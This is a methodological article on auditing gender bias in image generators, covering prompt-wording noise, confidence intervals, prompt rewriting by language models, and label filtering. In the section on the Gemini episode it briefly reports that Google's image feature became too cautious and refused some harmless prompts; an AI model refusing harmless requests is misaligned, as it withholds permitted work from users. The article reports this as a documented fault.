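To calculate their prompt sensitivity index, Gupta and Brown take the standard deviation of each occupation's five shares of men, then average it over the 20 occupations. The index rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 in version 2.1 and SDXL, and to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing, and that occupations historically held by women are more sensitive than those historically held by men.

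However, the index also includes sampling noise, which is large with only 20 images per prompt. Gupta and Brown do not separate this noise from real differences between templates, but their published averages allow a rough check, which is not part of their paper. If all five templates had the same true share, the measured shares would still vary with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/20). That is 9.4 points at a share of 77%, the average for version 1.5, and 10.2 points at 70%, the average for version 3 Medium.

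Both figures are upper limits, because many occupations have shares near 100%, where noise is smaller. The average distance from parity, which Gupta and Brown also report, gives a tighter limit. Subtracting the square of that limit from the square of the index and taking the square root gives a rough minimum for the real spread.

| Version | Share of men | Index | Most that chance would give | Real spread, at least |
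|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 9.6 points | 9.1 points | 3 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 12.0 | 8.7 | 8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 12.0 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 13.3 | 9.1 | 10 |

Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the index in version 1.5 and about half of its square in version 3 Medium. But it does not easily explain the rise, because the limit on noise is the same for the oldest and newest versions. The index also has a sampling error of roughly 1 point for each version, if the occupations are treated as independent. The total rise of 3.7 points is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The last step, from 12.0 to 13.3, is less than one standard error, so the data support a rise between the first and last versions but not a steady increase.

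The higher index for historically female occupations is partly to be expected from chance. Their average share of men is 57.6%, and at that level chance alone can produce up to 11 points. For historically male occupations, with about 95% men, chance can produce up to 5 points. A real effect of wording would also look smaller for the historically male occupations, because shares near 100% have less room to change.

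Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds throughout, which complicates these calculations. If some seeds tend to produce a man whatever the template, the choice of seeds affects all five templates alike, and its effect partly cancels when the templates are compared. The index would then have less random error than the table allows for, and more of the spread would be real. But each version's overall share would be less certain than the paper's margin of 1.8 points suggests. The paper calculates that margin as if each version's 2,000 images were independent, although they start from only 20 seeds.

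A shuffling test would handle both problems. For each occupation and seed, the auditor randomly reassigns the five template labels among the images, then recalculates the index. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what the index would be if wording made no difference. *IMPLICIT-Bench* ran a similar check with three images per prompt, comparing 246 subjects in a scene with the same subjects in a plain "a photo of" template. The mean squared difference in lean was 0.198 with the real labels and 0.095 with shuffled ones, so about half the apparent effect of the wording was noise.

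### One template against an average of five

Gupta and Brown also compared the four open versions with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. They gave GPT-image-1 only the first template, 20 times per occupation, but averaged the open versions' results over all five templates. The open versions showed 84.5% men. The paper's text reports 68.5% for GPT-image-1, which is impossible because 100 images can only give a whole-number percentage. The results for the separate occupations average 70%.

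The gap of roughly 15 points could come from the model, the template or both. Gupta and Brown could remove the effect of the template without generating new images, because they already have 400 images of these occupations from the open versions with the first template. The choice of occupations is harder to correct, because they picked the five they judged most stereotyped after seeing the open versions' results, which puts those versions at a disadvantage. They describe the comparison as exploratory and its practical effect as small.

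### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had a similar problem with words. In a typical experiment, people read a few dozen words of two kinds, and researchers tested whether one kind took longer to read. Their tests allowed for differences between people but treated the words as if no others existed. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that such a test cannot support a claim about language in general, because the words are a sample, just as the people are, and another set of words might give a different result.

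Ignoring this can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the two conditions did not differ. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one of the two samples gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

The same can happen in an image audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether office settings produce more men than outdoor settings, and writes five prompts for each, with 200 images per prompt. Suppose also that the average share of men over all such prompts is 70% for both settings, with a spread of 10 points between prompts within each setting. A standard test on the two sets of 1,000 images would give a significant result about 54% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

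A dispute about language models shows how much the correction can matter. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark took 100 school mathematics questions and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Its creators reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and accounted for the 5,000 variants coming from only 100 questions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed the effect in four of the eight. An auditor of image generators could make both mistakes by counting images instead of prompts and by comparing prompt variants that are not equivalent.

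The remedy is a larger sample of whatever the researcher wants to generalise over. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about brain scans. Most researchers would doubt a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many accept comparisons based on very few stimuli.

### A fixed list or a sample

Prompts do not always count as a sample. If a slide-making program can send only five different prompts to the generator, an audit of those five covers every possible prompt, and the choice of wording adds no error. According to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, the decision to treat groups as a sample can depend on whether the researcher wants to extend the results to new groups. In an audit, the new groups are untested wordings.

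The two views give very different margins for the same data. With five prompts, 200 images each and the figures from the first example, the 95% margin is about 3 points if the result describes only those five prompts and about 13 points if it describes the population they came from. The second margin is more than 1.96 times the standard error of 4.7 points because the auditor has to estimate the spread between prompts from only five values.

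A long but finite list of prompts falls between these cases. If the auditor draws K prompts at random from a list of N, the first term of the variance becomes (1 − K/N)τ²/K. Testing 50 of 200 wordings cuts that term by a quarter, and testing all 200 removes it.

The formulas assume that wordings are drawn at random, but auditors usually choose them by hand. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models in education, treats three prompting strategies as a sample from a wider universe of common strategies. That assumption would be weak for five templates by the same author, which probably resemble each other more than users' requests do, so the measured spread would be too small. A better procedure is to collect a few hundred candidate wordings, remove those that fail the checks for neutrality and meaning, and test a random selection of the rest.

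### Intervals that account for prompts

The simplest interval treats each prompt's share as a single observation. The auditor calculates the standard deviation of the K measured shares, divides it by √K, and multiplies by the value from Student's t distribution for K − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, that value is 2.78 with five prompts, 2.26 with ten and 2.01 with 50. The measured shares contain sampling noise, so the interval covers that noise as well as the variation between prompts.

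If prompts have unequal weights or numbers of images, the auditor can resample whole prompts instead, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Each round draws K prompts with replacement, keeps all the images from each, and recalculates the average. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *IMPLICIT-Bench* uses this method to resample its triplets. CLIP scored 67.7% of the neutral images in the kept scenes as leaning towards the stereotype, with an interval from 66.1% to 69.2%. Treating all 5,493 images as independent would have given a margin of 1.2 points instead of about 1.6, a modest difference because each scene has only three images.

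The unit to resample is the largest group of related prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of language models, has 1,575 prompts in 315 families, each with one original and four variants. Resampling single prompts would treat five versions of one question as five independent questions. Likewise, if an audit uses ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests and aims to describe requests in general, the unit to resample is the request, with all its paraphrases.

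Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few prompts. With five prompts and similar numbers of images for each, a bootstrap interval is about 63% as wide as a t interval. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests with related questions, have the same weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that ordinary, clustered and bootstrap intervals all missed the true value too often in small samples.

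They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In an audit, each prompt would have its own group share. This method reached the intended accuracy at every sample size, though the data in the main simulations came from the same model the method assumes. Under other assumptions, it generally did no worse than the standard intervals.

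Bowyer and colleagues also favour the Wilson interval over the usual formula when estimating a share from a single prompt's images. If all 20 images show men, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Mixed-effects logistic regression is the most flexible tool. It models the log odds that an image shows a man as

log[p/(1 − p)] = b + (effects of model, occupation and context) + u(s),

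where u(s) is a random shift for prompt s, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The program estimates the standard deviation of these shifts along with the other effects. Working with odds also suits shares near 0% or 100%, where the same shift changes the percentage much less. To report an average share, the auditor has to convert the result back to percentages, averaging over the fitted distribution of prompts.

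Długosz and colleagues used a regression of this kind, with a random shift for each question. Some of their fits failed, so they repeated the regression 2,000 times on resampled questions and took the interval from those results. With few prompts, the estimated variance between prompts can also be badly wrong. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, cites a common guideline of at least five groups (here, prompts). *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that with fewer, the variance estimate can collapse to zero. The regression would then leave out the effect of wording and give the same narrow margin as the standard formula. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, also caution that the estimate can be imprecise with few groups. In simulations, Gomes found that having few groups affected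 comparisons between conditions less than it affected the variance estimate.

When two generators receive the same prompts, the auditor should calculate the difference for each prompt and build the interval from the K differences. If a wording favours men on both generators, most of its effect cancels. Gupta and Brown instead compared versions, with 2,000 images each, using chi-squared tests that treated every image as independent. The share of men was on average 10.9 percentage points lower for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than for SDXL. The differences for each of the five templates would show whether that improvement is likely to hold for other wordings.

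### Using a pilot to plan the audit

An auditor needs to estimate how much results vary between prompts before deciding how many prompts to test. This spread differs between models. Across Balestri's four phrases, it was about 33 points for GPT Image 1.5 and 6 for Gemini. It also depends on the outcome being measured. Haase and colleagues sent ten prompts to 12 language models, 100 times each, asking for unusual uses for a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in their number. A pilot that measures gender may therefore be a poor guide to the spread for age or skin tone.

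A pilot might use 20 wordings with 20 images each. Suppose the measured shares average 70% with a standard deviation of 14.1 points, which is a variance of about 200 squared points. The auditor estimates the noise in each share as k(n − k)/(n²(n − 1)), where k of the n images show the group. If these estimates average 100 squared points, the remaining 100 come from the wording, and the estimated spread is 10 points. With 20 wordings this estimate is still rough, and the true spread could easily be 6 or 13 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the spread is too small for the pilot to detect, but it may not be zero.

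The auditor can then put the estimates into the variance formula. For a 95% margin of about 5 points, the auditor would need either 32 prompts with 20 images each (640 images) or 80 prompts with five images each (400 images). With 200 images per prompt, the auditor would still need 18 prompts (3,600 images).

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar pilot for language models, with 100 questions and ten runs of each. More runs are worthwhile until the noise variance divided by the number of runs is much smaller than the variance between questions. In the example, the noise variance after this division equals the variance between prompts at 20 images per prompt and is a tenth of it at 200. This rule shows when more images per prompt would add little, but the number of prompts depends on the margin of error the auditor wants.

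### Are three to five phrasings enough?

Gupta and Brown advise auditors to test at least three to five phrasings for all relevant occupations. That is a sensible minimum for finding out whether wording matters, but it is usually too few to measure how much it matters or to estimate an average over wordings. The table assumes a spread of 10 points, a bell-shaped distribution of true shares and unlimited images per prompt.

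| Wordings | 95% margin for the average | 95% interval for a measured spread of 10 points | Chance that a new wording falls outside the tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 points | 5 to 63 points | 50% |
| 5 | ±12 | 6 to 29 | 33% |
| 10 | ±7 | 7 to 18 | 18% |
| 20 | ±5 | 8 to 15 | 10% |
| 50 | ±3 | 8 to 12 | 4% |

Small prompt sets can also miss a reversal. On GPT Image 1.5, three of Balestri's four phrases produced a majority of men, while "someone" reversed the result. An auditor who tested three of the four phrases, chosen at random, would have had a one in four chance of leaving out "someone" and finding a majority of men for every phrase tested.

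Covering many occupations helps less than the number of prompts suggests. Five templates and 20 occupations make 100 prompts, but still only five templates. Suppose a spread of 10 points consists of a 6-point effect that each template has on every occupation and an 8-point effect specific to each combination of template and occupation. The specific effects largely average out over the occupations, but the shared ones do not, so the wording error in the overall average is 2.8 points. Giving each occupation its own five wordings, drawn at random, would reduce the error to 1 point, but any comparison between two occupations would then also be a comparison between their wordings.

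A few templates are enough for an overall average when the shared effect is small. Girrbach and colleagues found that their five subject phrases produced only slight leans on average across 3,217 scenarios, and concluded that the variations did not affect the validity of their results. This conclusion is reasonable for their averages over large groups of scenarios. For a single scenario, however, the five phrases are a sample of only five, so the margins in the table apply if the spread is 10 points. If a pilot showed a spread of only 3 points, five phrasings would bring the margin for one scenario below 4 points, given enough images.

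## When the system rewrites the prompt

In many current products, a language model interprets or expands the auditor's prompt before passing it to the image model. It does this under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't see. Two prompts that differ by one word may therefore reach the image model as very different descriptions or nearly identical ones.

### Where demographic detail can enter

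In a chat product such as ChatGPT, a request can pass through five stages:

1. **Conversation.** The chat model reads the request along with its system prompt, earlier messages and any personal settings. It may refuse, or reply without making a picture.
2. **Prompt rewriting.** The chat model writes a longer prompt. It may state a gender, age or ethnicity, or add a detail such as a beard that implies one.
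3. **Encoding.** In some newer generators the text encoder is itself a language model with its own system prompt, so the numbers it produces can lean towards one group even if no rewritten text exists.
4. **Image generation.** The image model fills in whatever the description leaves open.
5. **Filtering.** Classifiers block some finished pictures, which changes the group share if they block one group more often.

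Let q(r | s) be the probability that the system turns the typed prompt s into the text r. The share that users see is then

Σ q(r | s) p(r),

where p(r) is the group share when the image model receives r.

Suppose an image model shows 80% men for "a photo of a doctor" when nothing rewrites the prompt. A rewriter then specifies a man in 40% of its versions, a woman in 40% and no gender in 20%. Suppose also that the image model always follows a stated gender, and that the ungendered versions give 70% men because of the clothes and settings they add. The product then shows 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, or 54% men. The developer could change that figure by editing the system prompt, without altering the image model.

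Fixing the image model's seed does not remove this variation, because the language model can still return a different text each time.

### Skew in models that use a language model

The most detailed study of the language model's role is *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, which came out in December 2025 and which its researchers revised in 2026. Their benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts, with 256 at each of four levels:

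| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "an accountant" |
| Attribute | "Male accountant" |
| Attribute and context | "a male accountant is preparing financial reports" |
| Expanded | A long description that a language model wrote from "an accountant" |

The team made ten images per prompt with each of eight models. Four have conventional text encoders (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext). The other four (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) pass the prompt through a language model. The team used Llama 3.2 to label gender, age, ethnicity and appearance in the images.

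The bias score measures the distance from an even split between groups and leaves out any attribute the prompt states. It runs from 0 (even) to 1 (everyone in one group). The researchers used three gender categories, so equal numbers of men and women would not score 0. With the usual straight-line distance, they would score 0.5, and a split of 95% to 5% would score about 0.93.

On average, the four models that use a language model had higher scores at every level. Scores also rose with the amount of detail in both groups of models. The team repeated the labelling with two other judges, InternVL3 and GPT-4o, on six of the models:

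| Model | Uses a language model | Neutral prompts, InternVL3 | Expanded prompts, InternVL3 | Overall, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.756 | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | No | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.897 |

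Comparing neutral with expanded prompts is useful because the image model stays the same. Expansion raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score by 0.088, putting it above the scores of SANA and Qwen-Image on neutral prompts. The scores of those two models rose by only 0.033, perhaps because the models already add detail internally, or because scores near 1 have less room to rise.

However, some of the expanded prompts were no longer neutral. The language model that wrote them gave a cab driver "his weathered face", described a home health aide as "a professional woman in her late 40s", and made an agricultural scientist a middle-aged man with a beard. Unless the scoring treated these additions as stated attributes, they would raise the gender and age scores by themselves. They also show that a rewriter can make a neutral request gendered without any instruction about gender.

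### Can comparing models isolate the cause?

The two groups of models also differ in training data, size and design, so the higher average does not show that the language model caused the skew. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext come from the same developer and both have conventional encoders, yet they differ by 0.080 under GPT-4o's labels. That gap is larger than the 0.066 between the average of the four conventional models and the average of SANA and Qwen-Image.

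The ranking also depends on the measurement. With GPT-4o as judge, FLUX.1-Kontext scored higher than SANA. When the team regrouped ages into young, middle-aged and older adults, SANA scored 0.685, below FLUX.1-dev at 0.688 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.699.

A cleaner test would be to train two versions of one generator that differ only in the encoder. An easier test is to change only the language side of a finished generator, which the team did by removing the system prompt.

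### Removing the system prompt

None of the four default system prompts mentions gender or ethnicity. Qwen-Image's prompt calls for details such as colour, shape and texture, and SANA's for a vivid expansion of simple prompts. Even so, removing the system prompts weakened the link between occupations and gendered words in the encoders' numerical output. The team also had a language model write out its interpretation of each neutral prompt, and the text contained far fewer gendered words without the system prompt.

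The effect on the images was much smaller. The table also includes FairPro, the team's remedy.

| Model and attribute | Default system prompt | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Qwen-Image, average of four attributes | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5, gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| SANA 1.5, average of four attributes | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

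Without the system prompt, the average score fell by about 0.01 in each model, and SANA's gender score rose. The default instructions therefore explain little of the skew in these two models. Most of it must come from the language model's own associations, the image model or both.

The researchers also found that demographic attributes in the decoded text agreed with those in the images 64% of the time. They take this as a sign that bias passes from the text stage into the picture, but the figure should be compared with chance. If text and images each showed men for 80% of occupations, independently of each other, they would agree 68% of the time. Agreement above chance could also arise because both models had learned the same stereotypes. The decoded text is also only a probe. Qwen-Image's generator, for example, receives the encoder's numerical output, not a rewritten sentence.

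### What FairPro changed

FairPro replaces the fixed system prompt with a new one for each request. The language model reads the user's prompt, looks for stereotypes that might affect the result, and writes an instruction to vary whatever the user did not specify. A request for "a male art teacher" should still produce men, but of different ages and ethnicities. The image model needs no retraining, and the extra step adds about 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's.

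The average score fell by 0.058 for Qwen-Image and 0.086 for SANA, several times the effect of removing the system prompt. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by at most 0.003. But the images remained heavily skewed. Assuming the third gender category was rarely used, Qwen-Image's gender scores correspond to a change from about 95:5 to about 87:13 for a typical prompt. Age hardly changed in either model.

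A general instruction to be fair did worse than no instruction. When the language model wrote a fairness prompt without seeing the user's request, the score on neutral prompts rose from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt made little difference. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings, not the people. An auditor who learns that a product has a diversity instruction still has to measure its effect.

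### DALL·E 3 and the Gemini episode

Some developers have used prompt rewriting to change who appears in images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to specify more diverse people. The system added these details only to prompts it classified as leaving them unspecified.

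If the system adds demographic attributes to one paraphrase but not another, the group shares in their images can differ even if the image model would treat the original phrases alike. OpenAI warned that rewriting could also change a prompt's meaning or introduce new biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human attributes to nonhuman things.

In OpenAI's tests, tuning the system prompt raised an internal score for the desired rewriting behaviour from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3. OpenAI released the 64.0 version, partly to avoid delays for users. These scores can be compared only with one another and are not group shares.

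In February 2024, Google paused image generation in its Gemini app after critics objected to misleading depictions of the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

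Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved prompt rewriting, a system prompt or training, so the episode is not firm evidence about rewriting. It does show why an audit of one part of a system may not describe the product. The app used the image model Imagen 2, but Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models, and a test of Imagen 2 alone might have missed both faults. An audit that used prompts about modern occupations might also have counted the added variety as a success. Auditors can detect this kind of overcorrection by including a few control prompts whose context fixes the group, such as "The founding fathers", which OpenAI has used in its own tests.

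### What auditors can switch off or record

As of early December 2026, OpenAI offers two programming interfaces for its image models. The Image API calls the image model directly. In the Responses API, a chat model calls the image model as a tool and automatically revises the prompt. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A similar addition to a prompt about a nurse could affect who appears in the image.

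Using the Image API avoids the chat model's revision, but the image model may still add detail. A "complexity" setting controls how much it plans before drawing. The default is the highest level, and OpenAI doesn't describe any level as switching the planning off.

Other services have different controls. The table draws on Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* (as of March 2026), OpenAI's guide, and documentation from Venice, a smaller provider.

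| System | Can the auditor avoid rewriting? | Can the auditor see the new text? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's Azure, retired in March 2026 | No | Yes, in the "revised_prompt" field |
| Imagen 3 and 4 on Google Cloud | Yes, by setting "enhancePrompt" to false | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| OpenAI's Responses API | By using the Image API instead | Yes, in the "revised_prompt" field |
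| Venice | Yes, rewriting is optional | Yes, in a response header |

Google's 30-word limit could leave gaps in an audit that compares short and long variants, because the log would contain rewritten text only for the short ones. On Venice, a missing header means the image model received the original prompt, which is worth recording because some requests may be rewritten and others not.

Chat products reveal less about rewriting. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the product rewrites ordinary prompts. The 2.0 card does describe a thinking mode that can search the web and turns a basic prompt into a "thought-through final image". The Decoder reported that extended outputs with thinking were available only on paid plans, so two users on different plans who type the same prompt may be using different systems.

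Google's newer image models also reason before generating an image. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes this step in Nano Banana Pro, and Vercel, which provides access to many companies' models, lists "minimal" and "high" thinking levels for Nano Banana 2. An auditor can compare the two levels but can't assume that the minimal level turns interpretation off.

### Auditing a system that rewrites

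The auditor first has to decide which system the result should describe. An audit of what ChatGPT users see requires images from ChatGPT, with its rewriting and filters in place, while an audit of the image model requires the most direct access to the model available. The chat product and each API are separate systems, so a share calculated from their pooled images would not describe any of them.

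If the service allows it, the auditor should run every prompt variant with rewriting on and off, and save the rewritten text with each image. The auditor can then count how many rewritten texts state a gender to see whether the rewriter added it. To separate the effect of stated gender from that of added context, the auditor can do a third run, removing the gendered words from the rewritten texts and sending the edited texts to the image model with rewriting off.

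In the invented doctor example, the original prompt produces 80% men and the rewritten prompts produce 54%. If the rewritten prompts produce 70% men after the gendered words are removed, the added context accounts for 10 percentage points of the drop and the stated gender for the other 16.

Rewriting also affects the sample size. In an example from Google Cloud, a request for two images returns two different rewritten prompts, so each image comes from a separate rewrite. If a service makes several images from one rewritten prompt, the auditor should resample rewritten prompts and keep each one's images together, as with images that share an original prompt.

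In a chat product, each request needs a new conversation with personal settings off. OpenAI's image tool may edit an earlier picture instead of making a new one, but auditors using the Responses API can prevent this by setting the tool's action to "generate". The log should include the subscription plan, the mode and the country. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it eventually wants to make pictures from underspecified prompts "more localized" to the user's location. The log should also include requests that produced no image, because some wordings may lead to more refusals than others.

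Every image needs a date as well as a model name, since a developer can change a system prompt without renaming the model. Sending the prompt variants in random order, rather than one variant at a time, keeps such a change from looking like an effect of wording. Repeating a small set of prompts at the start and end of the audit can reveal whether the system changed in between. Gaps in the record may be impossible to fill later. OpenAI shut down GPT-image-1 on 23 October 2026, so nobody can now rerun Gupta and Brown's prompts on it with rewriting on and off.

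GPT Image 1.5 was still available in November 2026, so there is still time to check whether rewriting could explain Balestri's largest result, a 72-point gap in the share of men between "a human being" and "someone". An auditor could generate 100 images from each prompt through each of OpenAI's two interfaces, the Responses API and the Image API. If the gap appeared only in the Responses API, the chat model's revisions would be the likely cause. If it also appeared in the Image API, the image model or its internal processing could produce the gap without those revisions.

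## How wording affects the labels and the comparison figures

An auditor who knows exactly what text reached the image model can still report a wording effect that isn't real, because someone has to label the images and compare the group shares with a reference value. Wording can distort the labels by changing how many images are usable, and the comparison by changing which training images or official statistics are a fair match.

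### Images that nobody can label

For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu and colleagues generated 6,000 images from 100 prompts with three open models, and two people labelled every image by hand. Each prompt began "a photo of one real person", followed by a job, trait, activity, object or place. The team added "one real" to get a single, realistic person, but 12.5% of the images were still unusable because they showed several people, nobody, or a person without a clear face.

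| Model | Men | Women | Unusable | Men among usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 49% | 39% | 12% | 56% |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the highest share of men when all images are counted, but SDXL has the highest share once the unusable images are dropped.

The losses were larger in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which studied 3,217 everyday scenarios. The team generated 3,217,000 images and kept 2,293,295, or 71%. They removed images that showed no person, nobody whose gender was clear, or at least one man and one woman. If fewer than 100 of a model's 200 images for a scenario were left, they removed those too. Unclear gender accounted for 302,829 of the removed images. In a sample of these, the people were blurred, tiny or partly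 hidden, and some pictures showed only infants or body parts.

The published counts imply that about 6% of the images were lost for occupations, 24% for places, 36% for objects and 38% for activities. These figures are by topic, so they don't show whether prompts with "a friend" lost more images than prompts with "someone". They might have, since a picture of a friend could easily include a second person.

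### How unequal losses create a false effect

Losing images always makes an estimate less precise, but it biases the group share only if one group loses a larger share of its images. Suppose an auditor generates 200 images from "a headshot of a welder" and 200 from "a photo of a welder at work". A human viewer would count 120 men and 80 women in each set, so the wording doesn't affect the gender split. An automated filter then drops every image without a clear face. In the workplace images, the men often have their masks down while most of the women have theirs up, so the filter drops a larger share of the men.

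| | "a headshot of a welder" | "a photo of a welder at work" |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women generated | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 |
| Men and women dropped | 6 and 4 | 60 and 8 |
| Men and women left | 114 and 76 | 60 and 72 |
| Measured share of men | 60% | 45% |

The audit now shows that adding "at work" changes the majority from men to women. The gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it would pass an ordinary significance test, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

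If the filter keeps a fraction k₁ of the men and k₂ of the women, the measured odds of a man are the true odds multiplied by k₁/k₂. In the workplace pictures, the measured odds are 1.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.83, or 45% men. If the filter removes half the men and half the women for a given wording, the measured share is still right. Two wordings are comparable if k₁/k₂ is the same for both, even if the filter removes far more images for one of them.

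Dropping pictures that show both men and women can also create a false effect, even when every label is correct. Suppose each person in a picture has a 70% chance of being a man, independently of the others. Pictures of one person will show 70% men. Among pictures of two people, 49% will show two men, 9% two women and 42% one of each. If the auditor drops the mixed pairs, men make up 84% of the people in the remaining pairs. In the hospital portraits study, "a surgeon" often produced a group and "a portrait of a surgeon" a single person. Comparing those two prompts under this rule could therefore show a large effect of the word "portrait" that came only from the number of people in each picture.

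Some auditors keep generating until each prompt has, say, 100 usable images. This equalises the sample sizes but does not remove the bias, because the replacements go through the same filter. A better method is to label by eye a random sample of the images dropped for each wording.

If the dropped images show people whom nobody can label, the auditor can find the lowest and highest possible shares by counting them all as men and then all as women. The headshot share would be between 57% and 62%, and the workplace share between 30% and 64%. These ranges overlap, so the audit has not shown that the wording matters. Pictures without a person should be left out of this calculation.

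### Errors in the labels themselves

Lyu and colleagues compared seven automated detectors with their hand labels. To score a model's bias, they take the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divide it by the total, and average over all prompts. The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. The second column shows how far each detector's score was from the true score across the three models (two for Face++, which failed on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium).

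| Detector | Error in the bias score | Clear images kept | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −8.8% to −4.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP, 90% confidence required | +8.8% to +27.0% | 19% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP with an "uncertain" option | +4.7% to +13.8% | 66% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2, which answers questions about images | +3.4% to +5.9% | 64% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
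| Face++, an online face-analysis service | −5.9% to +2.1% | 98% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| MiVOLO, an age and gender classifier | −2.9% to +0.9% | 99% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace, a face classifier | −5.6% to +1.5% | 98% | 98.7% | 88.3% |

The version of CLIP that requires 90% confidence correctly labels 98% of the images it keeps, yet it has the largest error in the bias score. It discards 81% of the clear images, which leaves an average of three or four of the 20 images per prompt. Such small batches look biased by chance. A perfectly balanced prompt would have an average score of 0.18 with 20 images and 0.50 with three. This probably explains much of the error, and why it was largest for Dreamlike, the least biased of the three models. With this version of CLIP, Dreamlike appeared more biased than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

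Plain CLIP has the opposite problem, because it assigns a gender even to a picture with nobody in it.

A detector can get a model's overall score nearly right while making large errors on individual prompts, because the errors partly cancel. MiVOLO's overall scores were within 3% of the truth, but its estimate of the share of men for a single prompt was off by an average of roughly 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. FairFace's estimates were off by about 3 to 5 points. An audit of wording compares individual prompts, so these errors matter more than the error in the overall score.

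All seven detectors were less accurate on women than on men. If a is the accuracy on men, b the accuracy on women and p the true share of men, the measured share is

m = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

With the accuracies for Face++, a true share of 50% men would be measured as about 61%, and a true share of 70% as about 76%. The detector overstates the share of men for both prompts and shrinks a 20-point wording effect to 15 points. An auditor who knows the detector's accuracy on men (a) and on women (b) can recover the true share p from the measured share m with p = (m + b − 1)/(a + b − 1). This works only if the accuracies are the same for every wording, and a wording that adds helmets or short hair could lower the accuracy on women. The hand-checked sample therefore needs enough images from each wording to measure the accuracies separately.

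Gupta and Brown had a person check DeepFace's labels on 50 images, who agreed with 48 of them. With five templates, that is about ten images each, too few to show whether accuracy varied by template. They report that DeepFace found a face in every image, but they had turned off the setting that rejects images without one, so a workplace picture with no visible face could still have received a gender label.

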